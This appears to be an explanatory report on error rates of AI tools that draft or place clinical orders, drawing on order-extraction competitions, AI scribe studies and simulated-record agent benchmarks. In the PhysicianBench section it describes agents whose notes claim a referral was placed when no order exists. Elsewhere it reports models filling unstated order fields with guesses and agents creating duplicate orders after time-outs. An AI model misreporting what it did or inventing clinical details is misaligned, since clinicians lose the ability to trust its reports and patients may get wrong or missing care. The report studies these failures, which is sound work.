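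Errors about sequence or cause could each produce a wrong order. If a record contains a March note recommending an MRI scan and an April report of that scan, an assistant that misreads the sequence may treat the recommendation as outstanding and draft a second order. If bleeding caused a patient's anemia before a new drug was started, an assistant that attributes the anemia to the drug may leave out the test that would find the bleeding. Both drafts would quote genuine facts from the record, so a reviewer who checked only that the facts were there would find nothing wrong.

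### Filling an empty field

An order form may require details that a visit note can leave out. Suppose a patient complains about a painful knee and the doctor, looking at it, says, "Let's inject that knee with a steroid today." The assistant has only the recording, which doesn't specify the left or right knee, and the order can't be submitted without that detail.

| Required field | What the recording contains | A plausible guess |
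|---|---|---|
| Side | "that knee" | Right, because an earlier X-ray was of the right knee |
| Dose | Nothing | A common dose for a knee injection |
| Reason | "painful knee" | Osteoarthritis, a common cause at the patient's age |

All three guesses are reasonable and may all be correct, but the finished form doesn't show the clinician that the doctor never named a side, a dose or a diagnosis. The form's design can make this worse. Developers often use software that forces a model's output into a fixed format. If the side field permits only "left" or "right," the model can't report that nobody specified a side. Adding a "not stated" option would at least make that possible.

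A model may also fill a field that it is free to leave blank. The closest test of this used prescriptions, not orders for procedures. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs of handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics and a list of fields to complete, covering medicines, diagnoses, allergies, recommended tests and administrative details. Two people had separately recorded what each page contained, and any value in a field that was absent from the page counted as a fabrication. Leaving a faint but recoverable entry blank counted as a miss, so a model could not do well just by leaving fields blank. The benchmark scores fabrication separately from accuracy, and no model did best on all four of its measures, so the model that reads a page most accurately is not necessarily the one that fabricates least.

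Some fabrications, such as an invented clinic detail, would be harmless. Somil and colleagues rank fabrications by danger, with invented medicines first and invented clinical values second, including laboratory tests that nobody requested. They always gave the models a form, so their results cannot separate the effect of the form from a general tendency to invent. A fair test would give the same model the same visit twice, once with required fields and once with permission to write "not stated," and compare the number of unsupported values.

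### Do newer models make fewer errors?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations." In the planted-detail test, however, GPT-5 accepted false details slightly more often than GPT-4o with default settings. When the models were warned to expect false details, GPT-5 failed in 7.67% of runs and GPT-4o in 23%. Hospitals that buy a newer model without changing the prompt could therefore miss most of the improvement.

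The type of error matters as well. In spring 2026, Allaf and Ozcan tested five models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of answers contained some hallucination, but most of these hallucinations were references that could not be verified. Only 10% to 16% of answers contained hallucinations that might change treatment, and no two models differed reliably on this measure. A model can therefore look much safer on an overall hallucination score mainly because it cites fewer doubtful papers, which is of little use to someone reviewing an order for a scan.

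Strong models still had trouble with clinical detail in 2026. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) scored Gemini, GPT and Claude models against checklists written by experts. The models met 80% to 90% of the most trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones. The comparison included only five tasks, and all three models failed one of them, about a twin pregnancy complicated by asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure). Many of the failures were omissions rather than false statements, but omitting a test that a patient urgently needs can be nearly as dangerous as stating something false.

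These studies measure different things, so they do not show a single trend. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helps on many medical questions, and newer models do more of it. The newest model in the planted-detail tests is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later models may do better without a warning, but a hospital would be unwise to assume so until someone repeats the test on them. It could run its own version cheaply by planting false details in test records, which the Mount Sinai researchers recommend before clinical use.

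### Why confidence is a poor guide

If a model reliably expressed uncertainty when it was wrong, clinicians could concentrate on the doubtful orders. Researchers call this calibration. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates it with a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 30% chance of rain are followed by rain 30% of the time. A calibrated assistant that was 95% confident about which side of the body a procedure was for would be right 95 times in 100.

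Language models often answer when they should decline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions outside medicine. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 46% correctly and hallucinated on 49%. If it declined the remaining 5%, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about nine in ten of the questions it did not get right. An October version answered 44% correctly and hallucinated on 52%.

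Cautious wording does not solve this. When Allaf and Ozcan asked about things that did not exist, Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42.2% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%. They also compared how often hedged and unhedged answers contained wrong numbers, the only type of serious error they defined independently of hedging. They found one such error in 57 hedged answers (1.8%) and six in 443 unhedged ones (1.4%). Seven errors are too few to show whether hedged answers are more reliable, but they give no reason to trust an answer because it contains "may" or "possibly."

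When the GP in Shenzhen asked about medicines for a teenager with an inherited blood disorder, the assistant described the same drug as "not recommended" and "generally safe." In the spinal cord case, he thought the assistant had invented an MRI finding it quoted, because he did not remember it from any radiology report. He later found similar wording in a neurologist's note. Sun and Sun argue that the assistant's smooth prose hid the difference between a documented finding and a guess, which could make true and false statements hard to tell apart.

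Another approach is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. In the Mount Sinai evaluation of Epic's tool, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries had the same meaning. A clinician who sees one version cannot tell that the next might have differed. Kim and colleagues describe methods that measure such variation, but these can miss an error that the model makes every time. For example, a false diagnosis in the record could lead to the same wrong order on every attempt, which would make the model appear certain.

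An assistant's confidence in each detail of an order can be well calibrated and still overstate the chance that the whole order is right. If an order has five fields and the assistant has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all five will be right only 77% of the time. Order forms also usually have no place to record doubt. A note can include the phrase "probably the left knee," but the form records "left," whether the doctor said it or the assistant guessed.

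## How often is an order drafted from a conversation wrong?

No independent study appears to have measured how often AI-drafted orders are wrong in real clinics. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 competition on mock consultations, in which the best system scored 81.8 out of 100 for finding the right set of orders. Studies of AI-written notes add indirect evidence, because a mistake in a note can also end up in an order.

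### From speech to an order

Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript with numbered lines. A language model then looks for the points where the doctor decides to do something and drafts an order for each. In MEDIQA-OE 2025, the competition Microsoft researchers ran, every order had four fields: type (medication, laboratory test, imaging or follow-up), description, reason, and provenance (the transcript lines it came from).

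*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with heart failure, diabetes and acid reflux. The doctor starts the patient on Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, at 40 milligrams a day. For the diabetes, the doctor wants a hemoglobin A1c, a blood test of long-term sugar levels, in "like a month or so." For the reflux, the doctor says to continue omeprazole, a stomach drug.

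The correct output contains two orders, the Lasix and the blood test. The omeprazole is not an order because the patient already takes it and the doctor did not explicitly renew the prescription. Software that only searched for drug names and doses would draft an order for it anyway.

The reference answer for the blood test is "hemoglobin a1c," without the month. An assistant could therefore leave out the timing without lowering its score, although the scheduling desk would not know when to book the test.

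Hospital software must also match the description to an entry in the hospital's catalogue of orders, a step the competition did not test. Singh, Saikia and colleagues (2025), in *JEDA*, describe a search tool from Oracle Health that does this. It accepts direct commands, such as a request for a chest X-ray, and conversation that only implies an order, such as a remark that a worsening cough might be pneumonia. They trained it on about 320,000 conversation-order pairs from real visits and tested it on about 1,400 later pairs. Every pair included an order that a clinician had signed, so the test could measure whether the tool found the right order, but not how often it would propose one when the doctor wanted none.

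### The MEDIQA-OE competition

Medically trained annotators wrote the reference answers by reading mock consultations from two existing collections, ACI-Bench and PriMock57, and listing the orders as a doctor would enter them in the EHR. The same Microsoft group describes the resulting dataset, SIMORD, in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025).

Even the trained annotators sometimes disagreed about the orders in a conversation. Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, report that their agreement had a kappa of 0.768, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when people agree completely. Another competing team, Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues (2025), in *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, found that the annotations were sometimes inconsistent about what counted as an order.

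The final test had 100 consultations. Corbeil and colleagues' overview says it had 255 orders, but that number probably belongs to a separate practice set, also of 100 consultations. Both teams' papers give it for the practice set, and the SIMORD paper describes the competition's test as an additional set. The 255 orders consist of 117 medications, 71 laboratory tests, 41 follow-ups and 26 scans. There is no category for referrals or operations.

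The overview ranks six teams, although Karim and Uzuner count 17 participants and 105 submissions. All scores are out of 100.

| Team | Model | Match | Description | Reason | Type | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WangLab | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 81.5 | 63.0 |
| silver_shaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 64.1 | 41.3 | 74.7 | 60.4 |
| MISo KeaneBeanz | Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 48.4 |
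| EXL Health AI Lab | MedGemma 27B | 67.7 | 54.5 | 30.5 | 66.2 | 52.5 |
| MasonNLP | Llama 4 17B | 55.5 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 |
| HerTrials | Llama 3.2 3.2B | 31.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |

The match score covers invented and missed orders together, and the other four scores cannot exceed it. WangLab's type score is almost equal to its match score, so once the system had found an order, it nearly always classified the order correctly as a drug, test, scan or visit.

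The reasons for orders were much harder to draft correctly. Doctors often scatter them through a conversation, and Karim and Uzuner found that about a fifth of the reference orders had no reason. The low scores for reasons still matter for imaging, because radiology staff rely on the typed reason when they choose how to run a scan.

Instructions seem to have made a large difference. The organizers' GPT-4o entry, which used a simple prompt and one example, had a match score of 63.6. WangLab scored 18 points higher using a model from the same family, but it gave the model detailed rules and used software to force the output into the right format.

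More elaborate reasoning did not help in the EXL team's experiments. Its larger model averaged 0.549 out of 1 when given one worked example, and 0.370 when prompted to reason, act and check in repeated cycles. Balachandran and colleagues found that the extra steps sometimes introduced false links between parts of the conversation. Step-by-step reasoning reduces hallucinations on many medical questions, but identifying orders in a conversation may depend more on close reading.

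### What the match score counts

Suppose a set of consultations contains ten true orders. An assistant drafts nine, eight of which match. It has invented one order and missed two.

- **Precision** is the share of drafted orders that match: 8 ÷ 9 = 88.9%.
- **Recall** is the share of true orders that the assistant found: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%.
- **F1** combines the two: 2 × 8 ÷ (9 + 10) = 84.2%.

The match score is an F1. It would also be 84.2% if an assistant drafted ten orders, and eight of them matched the nine true orders. That assistant would have invented two orders and missed one. The two assistants would have identical scores but create different risks for patients, since an invented order can lead to an unnecessary procedure and a missed one can delay a diagnosis.

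Some apparent errors are also harmless. The Microsoft researchers noticed that when a doctor listed several laboratory tests in a single turn of the conversation, models sometimes combined them into one order. The scoring software counts the other tests as missed, although a clinician reading the draft would see every test.

Other errors barely lower the score. The software pairs drafted orders with true ones by the words their descriptions share, and nothing else in the pair affects the match score. The description score measures wording, but crudely. If the true order is "MRI of the right knee," a draft for "MRI of the left knee" shares four of five words and scores 80%. A correct draft worded "right knee magnetic resonance imaging" shares only two words and scores 40%.

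A score of 81.8 therefore doesn't mean that 18% of the orders were wrong. The rate of clinically serious errors could be lower or higher, and clinicians would have to read the drafts to find out.

Karim and Uzuner read some of the orders their system drafted. For a patient with a very high white blood cell count, the doctor wanted the count repeated in two to three weeks, but the system drafted "complete blood work" and left out the timing. In another consultation, which contained only medication orders, it invented an email follow-up in one month. On the final test it drafted roughly 430 orders, of which 57 had no stated reason and 11 had descriptions containing text absent from the transcript. The system ranked fifth, so stronger ones probably made fewer such errors.

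The MasonNLP system also labelled a few practice orders as "surgery" or "referral." The scoring software excludes any order outside the four permitted types, so an invented order labelled "surgery" would not lower the score.

### Newer models and vaguer speech

In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those in the 2025 systems, on the MEDIQA-OE test. With a standard prompt, it had a match score of 70.1, lower than that of WangLab's GPT-4 system, which used detailed rules.

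The Amazon team then gave the model the true orders and asked it to write them out, but the score rose only from 70.1 to 76.4. Most of the original shortfall from 100 therefore came from how the model worded or divided the orders and how the software scored them, not from missing information. When the team repeated this with altered transcripts but the same true orders, scores ranged up to 84.9, so a gap of a few points between two systems may mean very little.

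Another language model altered about 20% of each transcript to imitate the flaws in real speech. Cohen and colleagues measured the match score before and after letting the assistant ask up to five short questions.

| Change to the transcript | Example | Score without questions | Score with up to five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Misheard words | "Losartan" becomes "Lorazepam" | 67.4 | 68.1 |
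| Missing remarks | A remark about chest pain disappears | 51.3 | 65.9 |
| Implied details | A drug and dose become "same as last time" | 54.0 | 69.1 |
| Everyday wording | "Order a lipid panel" becomes "run some bloodwork" | 52.2 | 65.2 |
| Gestures | "Left hand" becomes "this side" | 71.1 | 69.7 |

Scores fell by 16 to 19 points when remarks were missing from the conversation, details were only implied, or the doctor used everyday words. Asking clarifying questions recovered most of the loss. But the answers came from a simulated clinician who could see the correct orders, so a busy doctor would probably help less.

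The last row is the most worrying for procedures because replacing sides and sizes with phrases such as "this side" did not lower the match score. Perhaps few orders in the test depended on those details, or the score did not detect when they were missing. In either case, a good match score is weak evidence that an assistant will order a scan of the correct knee.

Real visits are probably also harder than mock ones. Cohen and colleagues had the same model write notes from both kinds and measured what share of the facts in a reference note appeared in each draft. The drafts contained 86.7% of the facts for the mock visits in ACI-Bench and 81.5% for those in PriMock57, the two collections MEDIQA-OE draws on, but 45.9% for 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States.

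Much of that drop came from facts that nobody said during the conversation. According to the team's audit, about a third of the missing facts were only in the patient's record, and another third were examination findings that nobody said aloud. The drafting model left out another 14.9% that were in the transcript, and transcription errors explained 0.8%. A language model assigned these causes, and no human coders checked them. An order can also depend on unspoken facts, such as which knee the doctor was examining.

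### Errors in the notes

Notes offer a second view of the problem, although none of the following studies tested orders.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. The team worked at the company Tortus AI and was testing its own document-writing software. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which puts the team's rate at the bottom of the range.

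If each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). Errors tend to cluster, however, because one misunderstanding can affect several sentences. If they always came in groups of three, only about 15% of notes would contain any.

The 255 practice orders came from 100 consultations, or about 2.5 each. If 5% of drafted orders were wrong, and the errors were independent, about 12% of such consultations would produce at least one wrong order.

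In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe in their clinics to create 7,545 notes, and rated 356 of them for errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% misstated something from the visit or credited it to the wrong person. The physicians judged that 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

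Several of the errors concerned tests or referrals:

- One note left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The physician gave this the highest severity rating, 5.
- Another told the patient to have blood drawn in one week, when the doctor had meant one week before the follow-up visit. This was rated 2.
- A third stated that the doctor would place a referral when the patient already had a spine clinic appointment. This was rated 1.

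The physicians rated these mistakes as errors in notes. In a tool that also drafts orders, the second mistake could put a blood test on the wrong date, and the third could produce a duplicate referral. An error that is mild in a note might therefore have a larger effect on a schedule.

The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated their own visits, usually on the same day. Unlike an outside reviewer, they knew what had happened in the room, but they could have overlooked errors. The scribe dates from 2024, and current products may do better.

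### Comparisons with human notes

Researchers led by the Veterans Health Administration, the health service for American veterans, gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that the largest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

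Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two visits and wore masks in one, and one recording had background noise. The clinicians also wrote their notes for a study instead of between appointments, so the notes may have been better than usual.

A small trial of notes from ordinary appointments supports that explanation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by an AI scribe. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organized. They scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83), but with 18 pairs that difference could easily be due to chance.

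Both comparisons score the quality of whole notes. They do not count wrong orders, and a well-organized note can still name the wrong test.

### Drafted orders in live use

The obvious way to evaluate drafted orders in a working clinic is to record how many the clinician accepts, changes or deletes, but no independent study seems to report these rates.

*KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the scribe company Knowtex, proposes scoring AI-drafted material by the share that clinicians keep. For orders, each field would count separately. If a clinician changed "left" to "right" in an order with five fields, that order would score 80%.

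Their published result, however, covers only notes. Clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafted text across more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties. At that rate, they would change about ten words in a 500-word note. If the only error in such a note were the wrong side of the body, the note would score 99.8% if the clinician corrected it and 100% if the clinician missed it.

Kang and Zhang acknowledge that accepted text is not necessarily correct. They also caution that their figure combines clinical statements with standard template text that no clinician meant to change, and that some of the retained text came from earlier notes. At Davis, where the measure also counted words that physicians added, physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. Neither figure shows whether physicians read the unchanged parts carefully.

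Acceptance rates also leave out orders the assistant failed to draft. If a doctor asks for an X-ray and a referral but the assistant drafts only the X-ray, accepting that draft still gives a 100% acceptance rate. Kang and Zhang require a separate measure of completeness for this reason, but they did not publish their own result for it.

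## How often do agents working in the record get orders wrong?

An agent can create an order itself, without leaving a draft for a clinician to sign. No hospital appears to have published an error rate for agents that do this in live use, so the evidence comes from simulated records. In these simulations, the strongest agents now complete most tasks that involve a single order, but they do much worse on tasks that resemble a specialist's whole workup. In the main test of such workup tasks, from May 2026, the best model completed 46% on the first attempt.

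### How an agent places an order

Take the earlier example of an agent told to order a follow-up CT if the patient's last one is more than six months old. It works in a loop:

1. It sends a search request for the patient's past scans.
2. The record's software returns the matching entries, and the model reads them.
3. The model compares the dates and decides whether to search again, order the scan or stop.
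4. If a scan is due, it sends a create request with the details of the order. The server saves the order and confirms it, or returns an error.
5. The model writes a report for the doctor.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 14 tools for working in the record. Nine search it, four create medication orders, service requests, appointments or messages, and one saves files such as notes. For a test or referral, the main fields are the patient, the procedure's code and name, the priority and the reason. They don't include a separate field for the side of the body, so the results are a poor guide to left-right errors.

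The agent can make a mistake at any step. If a search returns more than 10,000 characters, the PhysicianBench software cuts off the rest and suggests a narrower search. An agent that ignores the suggestion could miss last month's scan and order another. The report in step 5 is ordinary generated text, so it can describe an order that the agent never created in step 4.

### Single orders

An earlier Stanford test, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks written by physicians and 100 realistic patient profiles. Most tasks take one step, such as finding the latest magnesium level or placing one order. The best model in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025).

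Scores have risen a long way since then. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that new instructions and easier tools brought GPT-4.1 to 91%. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for the medical model it introduces and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model in its comparison. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which worked through the record's screens with a mouse and keyboard, as staff do.

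That perfect score came from 30 tasks, so the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 10%. On 30 tasks from MedAgentBench's second version, the same model completed 86.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 26.7%, so a high score on the original tasks doesn't always carry over to similar ones.

The original test also never saves an agent's order. It checks that the request is readable, then reports success to the agent. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of injected errors, also describes this limitation. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 189 service requests in 1,000 runs, and none were in the record afterwards. Agents sent some orders to an address that the real server rejects and still received a success message. A good score therefore shows that the agent's request satisfied the test, but a hospital's software might have rejected it.

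Rejected orders are a common problem when the server is live. *Cura 1T* reports that, in tasks run on a working server, its base model often chose the right action but sent a request with a missing field or a wrong code. Further training on such requests helped raise the model's success rate from 84.7% to 97.3%, though the released version, which also had to do well on other tests, scored 94.0%.

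A single run also can't show how much an agent's orders vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. With some randomness allowed, the model Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs but not others, and on 28 the clinical content changed, such as the test or the dose. The benchmark's scores often didn't reflect these differences. On 22 tasks, all five runs received the same failing mark despite their different orders.

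The two models in that study were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and one of them was far more consistent when the researchers reduced the randomness. Larger models probably vary less, but a hospital can't tell how consistent a model is from a score based on one attempt.

### Whole clinical tasks

PhysicianBench saves each order in a simulated record and checks that it is there. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist reads the record and answers a primary care doctor's question. The tasks cover 21 specialties and require an average of 27 tool calls each. Eleven clinicians reviewed them.

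The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, or between six and seven per task. Ordinary code checks whether the record contains the right order. A second language model (an LLM judge) compares the agent's written reasoning with a list of required points. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. The table shows six of them.

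| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% |

The first measure, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt, which estimates how often the agent would succeed if a doctor asked once. The second, pass^3, measures reliability as the share of tasks completed in all three runs. In a typical run, GPT-5.5 completed about 46 tasks, but it failed about 18 of those in at least one other run. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, it would have completed only about 10% of tasks all three times (0.463³). The actual figure was 28%, which means that some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

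GPT-5.5 did best on workups and risk assessment, the tasks closest to ordering tests and scans, completing 54.9% of them. It completed 40.7% of treatment-planning tasks.

The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores lower than the agents' pass rates on individual steps. If checkpoints were independent and equally hard, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks. The real share of checkpoints passed may be lower, because one early mistake can cause several later failures. The published comparison includes no physicians, so it can't show whether a doctor with the same tools and strict marking would do better.

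### Failures and hallucinations

Only some of the failed checkpoints concern orders.

| What the checkpoint tests | Example | Share of GPT-5.5's failures | Average share, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Retrieve the relevant laboratory results | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | Choose a treatment or calculate a risk score | 42.5% | 50.4% |
| Carrying out actions | Order a CT scan or genetic test | 19.4% | 18.8% |
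| Documentation | Write a complete and safe plan | 28.1% | 18.4% |

These percentages are shares of all failures, not error rates for each skill. Reasoning may rank first partly because many checkpoints test it.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare in both, so GPT-5.5's 46% does not imply a hallucination rate of 54%. Most reasoning failures were incomplete answers or near misses, in which the agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. These omissions can still harm a patient.

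Some failures were true hallucinations. Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. GPT-5.5 more often reported what the record contained. It also made more tool calls on the tasks where it beat Opus, which suggests that part of its advantage came from searching more thoroughly.

When agents failed to carry out an action, the most common reason was what the researchers call an output gap, where the note describes the right action but the record contains no matching order. If an agent was supposed to place a cardiology referral and didn't, the error is an omission when the note recommends the referral and a false completion when the note says the agent has placed it. A doctor who reads only the note could easily assume in either case that the referral is on its way.

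### The adrenal case

The researchers published the log of one failed task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on behalf of a hormone specialist. The patient, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency (a shortage of the hormone cortisol), had messaged the clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat.

The disease has two main forms. In the primary form, the adrenal glands are damaged and may also stop making aldosterone, which helps control salt and blood pressure. In the secondary form, the pituitary gland stimulates the adrenal glands too little, but they continue to make aldosterone. This patient had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids.

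After a long series of searches, the agent retrieved a telephone note that named the secondary form and its causes, and it called the note "very informative." But it then diagnosed the primary form in its plan, mainly because of a high level of renin, an enzyme involved in blood pressure. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. The drug is not indicated in the secondary form and can raise blood pressure, and this patient already had hypertension.

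The error concerned a prescription, but a wrong diagnosis could also lead to unnecessary tests, and the plan did propose an antibody test to confirm the primary form. The agent had made 44 tool calls and written about 14,000 characters, so a busy doctor could have taken the plan for careful work. To catch the error, the doctor would have had to remember the original diagnosis or find the telephone note.

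Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues also count a missing cardiology order in this case as an output gap, which is debatable. They describe the referral as urgent, but the plan in the published log recommends it only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If that was the only mention of cardiology, an immediate order would have gone beyond the agent's plan.

### Newer models

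In June 2026, GPT-5.5 still ranked first on the PhysicianBench leaderboard. Later results come from different set-ups. In November, Qiao and colleagues gave ten of the tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, which completed one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash completed none.

Those scores do not mean that agents got worse after May, because there were only ten tasks and the agents had to read screenshots and click instead of sending requests directly. The researchers ran one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, both ways. Its average score on nine outside sets of tasks was 69.3 out of 100 with direct tools and 43.5 through the screens.

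Working through a screen also creates new ways to place a wrong order. GPT-6.1 Terra reviewed the logs of 601 tasks attempted by GLM-5.3-Flash and found that the agent had aimed an action at the wrong control or record in 98 of them. The agent often recovered. In one case, it tried to save an order for a vaccine booster but clicked the notes field. The form stayed open, and the agent then found the right button.

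*KlinikeBench* (September 2026) is a larger test of recent models, with 333 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but took all the required clinical actions in only 49.8%. GPT-6-astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly and took all the required actions in 39.3%. These figures fit the PhysicianBench results, in which agents were more likely to leave something out than to reach the wrong conclusion. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which tested the same two models on analyzing records but not on ordering, found that thorough searching also remains difficult.

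Better software around the model helps, but not consistently. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) added healthcare-specific support to eight agents in three simulated settings, and agents completed more whole tasks in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and setting. With GPT-5.4, the whole-task score rose from 33% to 36% on PhysicianBench but fell from 26.7% to 10.5% on a set of administrative tasks, even though the agent completed more of the intermediate steps in those tasks.

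### A simulated emergency department

The most favorable evidence comes from MIRA, an agent that Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in Nature. They tested it on 574 past hospital cases covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis and pneumonia. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, read the results and chose treatments, with more than 85,000 options available. Another language model played the patient, using the history in the real notes.

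Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, and the physicians diagnosed 78.1% correctly. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the procedures the hospital had recorded, compared with 38.3% for the physicians.

Ordering more does not fully explain MIRA's higher share. For most diagnoses, its requested procedures matched the hospital's record about as often as the physicians' did, and the physicians requested slightly more imaging. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians, but only about half as many as the hospital had.

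The 53.5% measures MIRA's agreement with the hospital's choices, which Kather points out in a supplement to the paper were only one of several reasonable courses. A mismatch is therefore not necessarily an error. MIRA did very well where treatment is standard, requesting all 124 of the keyhole appendix removals in the data, but it matched fewer procedures for pancreatitis and pancreatic cancer.

The simulation also could not show the harm of an unnecessary scan. If MIRA requested a test that the hospital had not performed, the software returned no result. In a real hospital, the patient would have had the scan, and an incidental finding might have led to more procedures.

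The researchers checked prescriptions more closely than procedures. A physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescription entries for 56 patients and found that the dose was correct in 97.6% and the route, such as oral or intravenous, in 97%. Three patients had duplicate or overlapping treatments, including one drug ordered twice. An error rate of 2% or 3% per field is low, but it adds up over the roughly eight prescriptions that the average patient had.

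MIRA's results look much better than PhysicianBench's, but the tests differ in ways that favor MIRA. Its patients all had one of eight common hospital diagnoses, and the researchers gave credit for each matching test or procedure. PhysicianBench uses questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and one missed detail fails the whole task. But MIRA's underlying model was already outdated when the paper appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so a newer one might do better.

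Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* stresses that such findings come from controlled or simulated settings. Kather suggests that real hospitals keep every draft pending until a physician approves it, which would make MIRA a drafting assistant.

### When the record's software fails

In most tests, the record's software works. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced six types of fault. Some searches failed temporarily or rejected a field name. Others returned old results, another patient's results, or results that conflicted with the official record. In the sixth type, a request to create an order timed out.

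Researchers tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes, on tasks adapted from MedAgentBench. After a fault, the models failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time, even on tasks they had completed without one. The researchers chose the faults, so these figures don't show how often agents would fail in a hospital. Larger commercial models might also recover better.

Time-outs are especially relevant to procedures. If an agent orders a CT scan and the request times out, the server may have saved the order before the connection failed, or it may never have received it. The agent sees the same message in both cases. The patient may end up with two scans booked if the agent sends the order again, or none if it doesn't.

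In 60 tests, the server saved the order but the reply timed out. The model Qwen3 8B, in its step-by-step reasoning mode, created five duplicate orders without a retry rule and 51 with an ordinary rule to retry failed requests. Retrying is sensible for a failed search but risky for an order, which may already have been saved.

The researchers' safeguard, MedGuard, looks for a matching order in the record before and after the request. It sends the order again only if no new one has appeared. With this check, none of the models created a duplicate in these tests. But it assumes that a saved order is visible immediately and that nobody else is adding orders at the same time. When the researchers briefly hid the saved order from the check, all four models they tested failed all 60 tasks. The second assumption could easily fail in a busy hospital, where a nurse and an agent may be working in the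 same record.

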